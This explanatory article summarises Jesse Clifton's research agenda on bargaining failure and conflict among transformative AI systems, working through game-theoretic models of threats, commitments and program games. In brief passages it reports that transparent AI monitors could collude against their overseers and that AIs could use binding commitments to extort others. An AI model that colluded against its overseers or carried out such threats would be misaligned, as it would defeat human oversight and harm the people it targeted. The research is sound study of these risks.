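# Jesse Clifton's research agenda "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence"

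## What the agenda is and what it counts as a bargaining failure

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, by Jesse Clifton (2020), is a research agenda about how catastrophe could follow if AI systems, or people and states that rely on them, fail to reach an agreement that would have left all of them better off. It gathers open questions from game theory, international relations, machine learning and philosophy, and suggests how researchers could work on them. "Transformative AI", or TAI, means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agenda covers both AI agents with goals of their own and narrow but powerful tools, because a government that bargains with the help of such tools can also end up in a war by mistake.

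### Origin and motive

When the agenda appeared, Clifton was a PhD student in statistics at North Carolina State University and a part-time researcher at the Effective Altruism Foundation, a small nonprofit. The foundation described Clifton as the "primary author" in its plans for 2020, but several sections grew out of notes by Lukas Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Three workshops in 2019 also helped the foundation work out its priorities.

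The foundation posted the agenda in instalments on the forum LessWrong, beginning with a preface in December 2019. The version on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is dated January 2020. The foundation and CLR are the same organisation, which dropped its old brand on 6 March 2020 and named Clifton as its new research director in a notice that day (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

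The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In the agenda's preface, CLR attributes such suffering to malevolence, accident or conflict, and considers conflict among the most important and most neglected of these sources, mainly because of threats. A threat works by raising the prospect of whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target is altruistic, that may be the suffering of others, and an AI system with vast resources could carry out such a threat on an enormous scale.

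The organisation first defined an s-risk as suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. A reader objected that this definition would seem to include a science-fiction future of many colonised planets, each much like present-day Earth, simply because of its size. The organisation was already reconsidering the wording, and changed it so that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering.

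CLR also wrote the agenda for people who do not share this concern. Its main audience was the AI safety and strategy community, with academics second. The same reader asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. A researcher at the foundation replied that it changes the order of priorities, and that the agenda favours directions that also look valuable to people with other aims.

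### Three small games

Clifton mostly uses the broad term "cooperation failure" for very costly inefficiencies between actors: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that go on destroying value for a long time. The narrower term "bargaining failure" became prominent later. In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk called reducing bargaining failure a major theme of the year's work, and Clifton (2021) used "bargaining failure" as the main term in *Collaborative game specification*. A bargaining failure occurs when the parties miss an agreement that all of them would have preferred to the outcome they get. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires each actor to end up *much* worse off.

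The two terms do not mean the same thing. A robber who gets a wallet by waving a gun has coerced the victim, and coercion is on Clifton's list, but there was no bargain that both would have preferred. If the victim refuses and the robber shoots, both lose, the robber because carrying out the threat takes effort and invites punishment.

The simplest models of such failures are games with two players and two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". A payoff table lists what each player gets from each combination of moves. These are the payoffs in the agenda, with the first player's number first:

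| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. So both defect and get −2, although both could have had −1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Switching to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Political scientists have often interpreted arms races this way. Both states would be glad if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm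 while the other keeps building weapons.

In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation should cooperate, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, and a player who expects defection should defect, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has a good equilibrium, where both cooperate, and a bad one, where both defect. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In two of its equilibria, one player drives on and gets 1 while the other swerves and gets −1. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, but if both drive on, they crash and get −10 each. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, driving on one time in ten. Swerving then has an expected payoff of −0.1, as does driving on (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so neither player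 can gain by changing strategy, and one game in a hundred ends in a crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, so Chicken is also used to model rival threats.

Clifton takes his general definition of a social dilemma from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Each player must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to cooperating alone, and to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. (Chicken, with these payoffs, only ties on the last condition.) There must also be "greed", a gain from defecting against a cooperator, or "fear", a loss avoided by defecting against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, each worth 1, while the Stag Hunt has only fear and Chicken only greed. This difference affects which remedies work, since a believable assurance that the other side will cooperate solves the Stag Hunt but does nothing for the other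 two.

### Why rational parties would fight

States on the brink of war keep secrets, negotiate for months and watch one another, all of which these tables leave out. For such cases Clifton turns to the literature on crisis bargaining. Its central puzzle is why states fight at all, since war is destructive and the two sides should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could keep rational leaders from finding one.

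Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* = 10 to each. The first would win a war with probability *p* = 0.6, and the war would cost each side *c* = 2. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* = 4 to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* = 2 to the second. If they can divide the territory, both countries would prefer any division that gives the first more than 4 and less than 8 to war.

Private information can close that gap. Suppose the first country believes it has a 90% chance of winning, and the second believes it has a 70% chance. They expect 7 and 5 from war, which add up to 12, so no division of 10 can satisfy them both. They would correct the mistake if they disclosed their strength honestly, but each side gains by exaggerating and knows that the other does too.

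Even when no one has private information, a settlement can fail because the parties can't make credible commitments. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. If one country is growing stronger, for example, nothing may hold it to a promise not to exploit that strength later, so its rival may prefer to attack while it still has a chance.

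The remaining explanation is that the stakes are indivisible, as with a holy site that neither side will share. Clifton lists all three explanations as Fearon's hypotheses, but Fearon gave this one less weight. The abstract of *Rationalist explanations for war* lists "essentially just two mechanisms", private information and the inability to commit. The reason, according to the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, is that most conflicts involve many issues, so some compromise is possible, and the parties could even draw lots for the prize.

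### A war that a simulation could replace

Clifton illustrates drawing lots with an example based on a case in an article by the political scientist Robert Powell. The two countries now cannot divide the territory, which is worth 10, and each may fight or surrender. If only one fights, it gets the whole territory and the other gets nothing. If both fight, the first country gets 4 and the second gets 2. Each therefore does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so both fight. But suppose they have a war simulator that both trust, and that the first country wins 60% of its runs. They could run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. The first country would then get 6 on average and the second 4. Each gets 2 more than it would from a real war, because it avoids the losses from fighting.

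The waste is equally clear after the fighting. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni 2022) calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. If the first country fights and wins, it ends with 8 and the loser with −2. If the loser had handed over the land without a fight, the first country would have had 10 and the loser 0.

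The simulation works only if the loser honours the result. Whichever country loses the draw holds nothing, while a real war is still worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second. If both expect the loser to fight anyway, the draw settles nothing and their payoffs are again 4 and 2. Breaking the agreement therefore has to carry a penalty greater than 4 for the first country and greater than 2 for the second, perhaps from an outside enforcer or the loss of a valuable reputation. As Powell (2006) put it, indivisible stakes "should really be seen as commitment problems".

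Information is a problem here too, because both countries have to accept the simulator's odds. The first country will prefer the simulation to war only if it puts its chance of winning a war below 0.8, since above that it expects war to be worth more than 6. The second must put its own chance below 0.6. Each country can therefore be more optimistic than the simulator by up to *c*/*d*, here 0.2, before the scheme fails. The costlier the war, the more the countries can disagree about the odds and still settle peacefully. A 2011 model by Fey and Ramsay that Clifton cites has the same feature. When each side's strength is private information, peace is possible only if war is costly enough, because a settlement must give each side what it would expect from war at its strongest.

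### What AI may change

Clifton expects failed bargaining to cause greater losses when the parties are more powerful. He also argues that AI systems could change how bargaining works, because they may be able to make stronger commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another better than people can.

In the example of the two countries and their simulator, a system that could bind itself, or hand over to a successor with no wish to fight after a lost draw, would make the promise more credible. A system that could inspect its counterpart would be harder to bluff. But these abilities would help a blackmailer just as much, and Clifton concedes that research on credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Machines may also be less able than people to make themselves credible in some respects, since they lack evolved signals such as visible anger.

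The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* names two obstacles to using commitment and disclosure to prevent conflict: computational limits, and early strategic pressures that could make it risky to adopt the technology. Even if the parties overcame both obstacles, they might still fail to coordinate, as in Chicken, or have preferences that favour conflict.

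### The research directions

The part of the agenda on strategy and governance begins with the number of powerful actors. Clifton doubts that a "unipolar" world, with one dominant actor, is simply safer than a "multipolar" one. A dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, but there would first be a contest for dominance, and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power keeps the peace. Clifton therefore asks which distribution carries the least risk of a catastrophic failure, and whether any policy could move the world towards it without feeding an arms race. The pace of progress also matters, because a sudden jump in capabilities would make it more likely that one actor ends up far ahead of the rest. Clifton also wants case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but acknowledges that it is unclear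 how far they would apply to AI.

One question about credibility is when agents would have an incentive to enter "program games", in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. The part on peaceful bargaining covers the weakness of the war simulator, which is that the two parties have to agree on the odds and could end up in a second dispute over them. They might defer to a third party, but that raises the question of what would make both trust its estimate. The same part also introduces surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats towards something harmless.

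Researchers can study some of these problems in existing machine learning systems. For instance, Clifton asks whether agents trained alongside one another will learn human bargaining habits, such as punishing unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Those habits also matter more directly, since people may go on deciding what their AI systems demand and concede. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject a very small share, although a purely self-interested player would accept it. They also tend to assume that their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do, and nobody knows whether they would assume this of a computer they believed to be highly intelligent. In one experiment Clifton cites, Kai Quek found that people playing a war game went to war much more often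 when nothing enforced their commitments, which supports the commitment explanation even for players who are far from perfectly rational.

A central question about human overseers is when people come to believe an AI system's commitments. Another question concerns AI delegates, which are systems that gather resources or provide safety on a person's behalf. An enemy could threaten either the delegate's resources or what the person ultimately cares about. The second kind of threat might be much worse, so it would help to know what leads a threatener to choose one or the other.

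The last part of the agenda deals with the foundations of rational agency. Standard decision theory describes an agent that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs and considers every hypothesis. Real agents cannot do this. Most people, for example, are unsure of the ten-billionth digit of π, even though the digit is mathematically determined. These limits matter when an agent decides whether to commit to a policy in advance. It may gain by committing, but it has reason to hesitate if it suspects that its model of the world is wrong. Clifton knew of no decision theory that accounts for hypotheses the agent has not yet thought of.

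Acausal reasoning concerns agents that cannot affect one another but whose choices are still linked, for instance because they think alike. The agenda illustrates this with an example that goes back to Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. Causal decision theory recommends D because it evaluates an action only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what the action indicates. If the players reason alike, one player's choice of C is evidence that the others are choosing C too, and each receives $38 if everyone answers C, compared with $5 if everyone answers D. Even if the players don't reason exactly alike, evidential decision theory recommends C if choosing it raises the expected share of the other nineteen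 who answer C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Clifton adopts a non-causal decision theory for this part of the agenda, partly because others can exploit agents that follow causal decision theory. Cooperation based on non-causal reasoning might extend to vast numbers of distant agents if the universe is large enough. But it first requires a precise account of when one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Similar source code is one possible criterion, but no one has rigorously defined what makes two programs similar.

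### Rohin Shah's objection

In the comments under the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, questioned how many people should prioritize this work. Shah thought it made sense for those who believe that s-risks, or risks of vast suffering, far outweigh existential risks such as human extinction. Shah reasoned that an AI indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer when it could simply do without them, so the most plausible causes of vast suffering are conflict and threats that are carried out. In Shah's view, everyone else should work first on indifferent AI, because that danger is more likely and easier to address by technical means.

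One reader disputed the premise, arguing that it would be an s-risk if a civilisation spread across galaxies devoted even 0.01% of its resources to simulations of nature or very realistic video games with suffering creatures in them. The reader added that this s-risk might be unusually easy to prevent, since few people would fight to keep the suffering. Shah replied that the claim had concerned only the biggest s-risks, those with widespread optimisation for suffering.

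Another commenter argued that many alignment proposals keep a human in the loop, so understanding when people come to believe an AI system's commitments matters for those proposals too, however much weight one gives to s-risks. Shah still would not recommend that work, calling it "decidedly less impactful than other options", but rewrote the comment so that it no longer seemed to dismiss the agenda for everybody else. Shah now wrote that other technical research addresses indifferent AI more directly, and added that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research. Flo, who had summarised the agenda for the same newsletter, was more favourable and expected its focus on cooperation to be useful under most value systems.

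Shah compares conflict as a source of suffering with indifference as a source of extinction. But a war between AI systems can kill people even if nobody intends to cause suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk later listed human extinction as a possible result of bargaining failure. For a reader who cares mainly about extinction, the case for the agenda then depends on how likely such a war is and how much research could do to prevent it. Nobody in the thread estimated either.

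## Threats and promises between AI systems

Two countries with a war simulator can avoid a real war only if each believes that the other will honour the simulated result. Threats also depend on belief, because the target has to believe that the threat will be carried out. Clifton examines threats with a game between a threatener and a target who meet only once. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target gives in or refuses, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Suppose that giving in lowers the target's payoff by 5 and raises the threatener's by 5, and that carrying out the threat lowers the target's payoff by 20 and the threatener's by 2.

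Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and cannot undo the refusal. The target can foresee that the threatener will back down, so it refuses and loses nothing. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has no reason to make the threat.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the threat works. If the threatener's strategy is to punish any refusal, the target does best to give in, and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment and lose the 2. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would not want to punish it. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, excludes this equilibrium by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, even points that the players never expect to reach.

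This result no longer holds if the threatener will face other targets later. It may then carry out a threat to build a reputation, since the loss of 2 is worthwhile if even one later target hands over 5 as a result.

People also punish when they have no reputation to gain. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who rejects an unfair offer gives up money to hurt a proposer who has already made the offer, which is equivalent to carrying out a threat. An AI system might do the same if people make its final decisions, or if it learned human-like habits by training alongside other agents.

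Finally, the threatener can change its payoffs with a commitment device. Suppose it deposits 3 with a third party, who will keep the money if the threatener backs down after a refusal. The threatener would then lose 3 by backing down but only 2 by punishing, so the threat is credible and the target gives in. An AI system might commit itself by modifying its goals or, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in its 2026 agenda, by deploying subagents with binding instructions that others can audit. Others will believe the commitment only if they can interpret the system well enough to check it. Clifton asks whether systems that are becoming more opaque would therefore hurry to commit while their overseers can still understand them.

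### Promises and preventive war

Promises can fail for the same reason as threats. Once the other side has done its part, the promiser may lose something by keeping its promise and gain nothing. Enforceable contracts often solve this problem, and Clifton cites research that links them to large gains from trade. But the law supports only some commitments. It typically doesn't let a threatener publicly ask to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. AI systems that could bind themselves to anything would not have this limit, and Clifton asks how different human societies would look without it.

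A reader of the agenda on LessWrong doubted that commitment matters so much when two states can divide the stakes and have no secrets from each other. The reader asked why either state would break a division that both prefer to war. Clifton replied with the case of a state that is gaining power, whose rival may start a preventive war because it cannot trust the current terms to last.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each, and a war would cost each of them 2. The first country would win a war today 60% of the time, so fighting now is worth 4 to it and 2 to the second. By next year the second country will be strong enough to win 90% of the time, so war will be worth 7 to it. It will then accept no less than 7 in a settlement, which leaves at most 3 for the first country. If the land yields nothing in the meantime, the first country does better to attack now. They fight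 even though both know the odds, the land is divisible, and an even split that lasted would give each country 5. A state that expects a rival's AI to improve much faster than its own could be in the first country's position.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems that can inspect one another may be able to make promises that people cannot. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's commitment has to depend on the other's.

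Program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, make conditional cooperation possible because each player's program can read the other's before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two programs' source code is identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma, the codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player switches to any other program, the codes no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the switcher gets −2 by defecting or −3 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, and nothing in the game guarantees that the players will choose the better pair.

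Exact matching is also fragile. One extra space breaks it, and if two companies wrote programs that behaved the same way but were worded differently, the programs would both defect. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 alternative responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its exact text. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level cooperates without simulating and every level above copies that move. With ε at 1%, this takes 100 levels on average, and a program that always defects can exploit the strategy only 1% of the time.

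A third kind of program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of such a program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked results of this kind by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), and also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They treat this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same abilities to collude against their overseers.

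Reading an agent's program helps only if that program controls the agent. In Clifton's example, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons at the same moment. A robot's code may output "cooperate" while its hand presses "defect". Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, might help close it. The Treaty on Open Skies, whose members agreed to overflights that monitor their military activities, may also offer lessons.

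### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Earlier research on program games assumed that the players had no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) removed that assumption in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their main example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. If the first country is confident enough that the army is weak, it will offer too little for a strong country to accept, and a strong country will fight.

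The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. A sneak attack is too risky as long as the attacker thinks that point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If the attacker gained 1 from a hit and lost 2 from a miss, for instance, it would lose 0.5 on average by guessing. After an inspection, the attacker would know where to strike, so the strong country may prefer war to disclosure.

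With conditional disclosure, the strong country commits to admit inspectors only if its rival has made a matching commitment to the settlement, which rules out the sneak attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that commitments of this kind can support a very wide range of agreements in equilibrium. An agreement must be feasible and must give each player at least what it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that nobody could gain by lying about their private information, but verifiable disclosure makes that condition unnecessary. If one player breaks the agreement, the others share their information with each other but not with the offender, so that they can punish it effectively.

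To avoid relying on exact copies, DiGiovanni and Clifton also extended Oesterheld's program to games with private information. Other programs can exploit the extended version, but a player can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where *u* is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. When ε is 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard, since neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet it. An agent would have to prove that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal information the agent wants to keep private. One proposal is to let copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything an agent has refused to disclose. A harder problem is that separately trained neural networks may be unable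 to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### Commitment races

Conditional commitments help only if the parties can see each other's conditions in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents may instead rush to commit first. An agent that chooses solely by expected consequences, ignoring how its options came about, will yield to a rival that has already committed, even if the rival did so in order to exploit it. Each such agent therefore wants to commit first, like the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

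In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs competing for the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either detects that they total 120%.

The AIs could avoid this clash if each demanded 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that will back down gives its rival a reason to demand more. If only one demand is revocable, the AI that made it ends up with 40% and the other gets 60%. Each AI may therefore prefer to make an unconditional demand and hope that the other backs down, which returns them to a game of Chicken. A compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding would let the AIs compare their demands, though they might then compete to act last within that period.

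Transparency can make these commitment races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device under construction and act before the rival can use it to make a commitment. But transparency also increases the incentive to commit, since a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger under which conditions.

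In a 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that highly intelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate, but argues against leaving the whole problem to them. Even well-aligned systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and by then people could have locked in bad bargaining behaviour. Fast-moving competition could also leave too little time to work out a solution.

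### When the two sides judge a threat differently

A threat can also end badly because the two sides disagree about its credibility. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers a target that doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself. The threatener has to guess how likely the target thinks a real commitment is.

The target still loses 5 if it gives in and 20 if the threat is carried out. If it believes the commitment is real with probability *p*, its expected loss from refusing is 20*p*, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.25. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, so it must believe the target's *p* is above 0.25.

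| Target's probability, as the threatener assumes it | Target's actual probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The target gives in and loses 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The threatener makes no commitment |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | The threatener makes no commitment, although it would have worked |

In the third case, the threatener expects the target to compare a loss of 5 with an expected loss of 8. The target actually compares it with an expected loss of 4, so it refuses and loses 20. Both sides reasoned correctly from their own starting probabilities. Clifton calls the difficulty of getting agents to start from the same probabilities the prior selection problem. With a shared prior, the threatener does not have to carry out its threat, but extortion can still succeed, because at a shared 0.4 the target gives in and loses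 5.

The model also assumes that the target keeps its prior probability after hearing the threat, which makes sense only if bluffers, who cannot commit, make the threat as readily as committed threateners do. If bluffers kept quiet, a target that heard the threat would know the commitment was real and would give in. If bluffers made the threat more readily, hearing it would make the target more sceptical.

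Developers could design their agents to derive the same probability from the same public evidence. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target would gain by understating how much it believed the threat. Clifton suggests that the developers agree in advance on how to measure how well a probability fits the evidence, at least for the most dangerous encounters. A commenter on the post objected that developers who could coordinate so closely might as well build a single agent. Clifton was unsure how likely that was, and wanted solutions that would work with less cooperation.

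### Why more evidence may not settle the matter

Agents may not converge on the truth about each other, even as they observe more of each other's behaviour. Clifton explains why in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021). Two theories about an agent can predict the same behaviour in every situation observed so far, and then no amount of data from those situations can distinguish them.

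Suppose a responder in the Ultimatum Game regards any share below 40% as unfair but rejects only shares below 20%. Its dislike of unfairness might be worth 15% of the pot to it and its hope of earning a tougher reputation 5%, or the two values might be reversed. Both theories fit every past game equally well.

Now a proposer meets this responder in a game that both know is their last, so reputation no longer matters. The responder will accept anything above 15% if the first theory is true, and anything above 5% if the second is. A proposer that starts out 90% sure of the second theory will offer just over 5%, because this gives it an expected 85.5% of the pot (0.9 × 95%), slightly more than the 85% it could keep by offering just over 15%. If the first theory is true, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing. A proposer that was initially undecided between the theories would have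 offered just over 15% and reached a deal.

Evidence from one-off games could show whether a responder really hates unfairness or only wants to seem tough, but agents facing a high-stakes threat may have no comparable encounters to learn from. Agents also have reasons to hide their motives, and a responder that wants to seem tough will behave as if it hates unfairness.

### Agreeing on a model of the game

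Agents could negotiate a common model of their situation and use it to reach an agreement, rather than hope that their beliefs will converge. Clifton calls this collaborative game specification. In a toy version, two agents play Chicken, but each sees the payoffs with some random error. The error determines which agent seems to gain more from driving on, and each agent follows its own estimate. In a quarter of the games, both drive on and crash. If they reported their estimates and averaged them, they could pick the same equilibrium from the resulting payoff table.

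The agents have an incentive to lie, since each can shift the average towards the equilibrium it prefers. Clifton proposes that an agent refuse the joint model if the two reports are too far apart. This discourages large lies, but honest estimates sometimes differ widely too, so the procedure will sometimes fail even when both agents use it as well as they can.

Agreement on a model doesn't guarantee peace, because war may be an equilibrium of the agreed game or the model may be wrong. For instance, two states that both underestimate the risk of a false alarm might agree to keep nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers. Clifton also worries that training agents to build explicit models and maximise payoffs could make them more dangerous outside negotiations. Developers would still have to coordinate on using the method and on how to choose among the shared model's equilibria.

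### How the research could backfire

The one-shot game shows why Clifton worries that research on credible commitment could help threateners. Without a commitment device, the target refuses and loses nothing, but it loses 5 when a device makes the threat credible. Similarly, DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't favor fair agreements over unfair ones, since it also supports very lopsided agreements that leave a player barely better off than under punishment.

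Clifton adds that naive use of idealised models can do harm, as some critics believe it did in Cold War strategy, and calls for research into the dangers of the work itself. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk responds by trying to advance cooperative kinds of commitment ahead of those that lock in incompatible demands.

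## Choosing among several acceptable agreements

The agenda describes one cooperative kind of commitment, which Clifton calls a "careful commitment". For example, two agents might want the same prize, worth 1 to each, and each can bind itself to a threat. An agent could commit to carrying out its threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, but if both do this, both threats are carried out. It could instead make a careful commitment to carry out the threat only if the other refuses a stated split of the prize, such as 50–50.

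To see whether an agent would prefer the careful commitment, Clifton compares the split with what the agent could expect from the original contest, which is a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each expects −0.1. Every split is better than that, even one that leaves an agent with nothing. (An agent that feels sure its rival will yield expects 1 from the contest and has no reason to share, so the comparison persuades only agents that are less confident.)

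Every split is better than the contest, so the agents can't choose one by comparing it with the contest. If each commits to 60–40 in its own favour, both carry out their threats. Clifton suggests that they calculate the split with a standard solution from bargaining theory. This works if both use the same solution and the same estimates of each other's payoffs, but a small difference in either is enough to make them carry out their threats.

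A series of alternating offers would be less likely to break down than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. But the agents could disagree about that procedure too, because it favours the more patient agent and the one that makes the first offer, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains.

### Four rules for a fair split

A welfare function scores outcomes for all parties together and so picks out one agreement as the best or fairest. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how welfare functions can conflict. Two players each choose a Bach or Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. They can also let a coin toss they both see decide for them.

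| Rule | What it favours | Choice in this game | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains less | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The best outcome that gives each player the same fraction of its highest possible gain | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

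A player's gain is its improvement on what it gets without an agreement, which is 0. With the coin flip, each player's expected gain is three quarters of its largest possible gain, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules select the same outcome.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which the two rules divide a prize differently. One agent values a share *x* of the prize at *x*, while the other is risk-averse and values its share at the square root of 1 − *x*. The Nash rule gives the first agent two thirds of the prize, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8%. If the agents had based careful commitments on different rules, this difference of less than five percentage points would lead both to carry out their threats.

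None of the rules is clearly right. Under the Nash rule, a player can end up worse off when there is more to share. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, removing an option that the rule did not select can change the result, because that option may have set a player's highest possible gain. The other two rules require a common unit for both players' payoffs. If the second player's payoffs in the concert game were rescaled to three times their size, Bach would total 7 and Stravinsky 8, and a utilitarian would switch from Bach to Stravinsky even though neither player's preferences had changed.

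Human behaviour doesn't settle the choice either. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but Clifton cites older experiments in which people often reached neither that solution nor Nash's.

### The learning game

A game can have several equilibria, and players who each aim at a different one can all do badly. This is the equilibrium selection problem, which the agenda discusses in only a few passages. In one, Clifton imagines two parties who agree on a welfare function, give their agents the strategies that maximise it, and have each agent punish the other for deviating.

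The problem became central in Clifton's April 2020 post on equilibrium and prior selection. Clifton models the deployment of AI as a "learning game". The players are principals, such as AI developers, and each makes a single move by releasing a learning agent that acts for it from then on. Each principal's payoff is the reward its agent earns for it over the long run. A set of agents is in equilibrium if no principal could have done better by releasing a different agent.

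A long game can have a vast number of equilibria. Clifton's example is an asymmetric game of Chicken that two agents repeat forever. When the first agent drives on and the second swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. When they swap roles, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 2. If they take turns driving on, the first averages 1.75 and the second 0.5. If the second drives on twelve times for every seven times the first does, each averages about 0.9. The second might demand even more, because it can hurt the first more than the first can hurt it. Any of these arrangements is an equilibrium if both agents punish departures from it.

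An agent playing one equilibrium can do very badly against an agent playing another. Suppose one expects to take turns and the other expects the twelve-to-seven pattern. Eventually both will drive on in the same round, and each will punish the other as the offender. Two companies could therefore train agents that are fair to their own kind but fight each other. Clifton concludes that nobody can judge whether an agent is safe without knowing how the other agents will behave. The companies could agree on a rule before release or, if that is too ambitious, on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters.

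### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested whether this happens to agents that learn by trial and error. Earlier research had mostly used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. They call it "normative disagreement" when principals have trained their agents on incompatible welfare functions. The asymmetric concert game has no obvious compromise. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin flip between the two concerts would satisfy every impartial rule.

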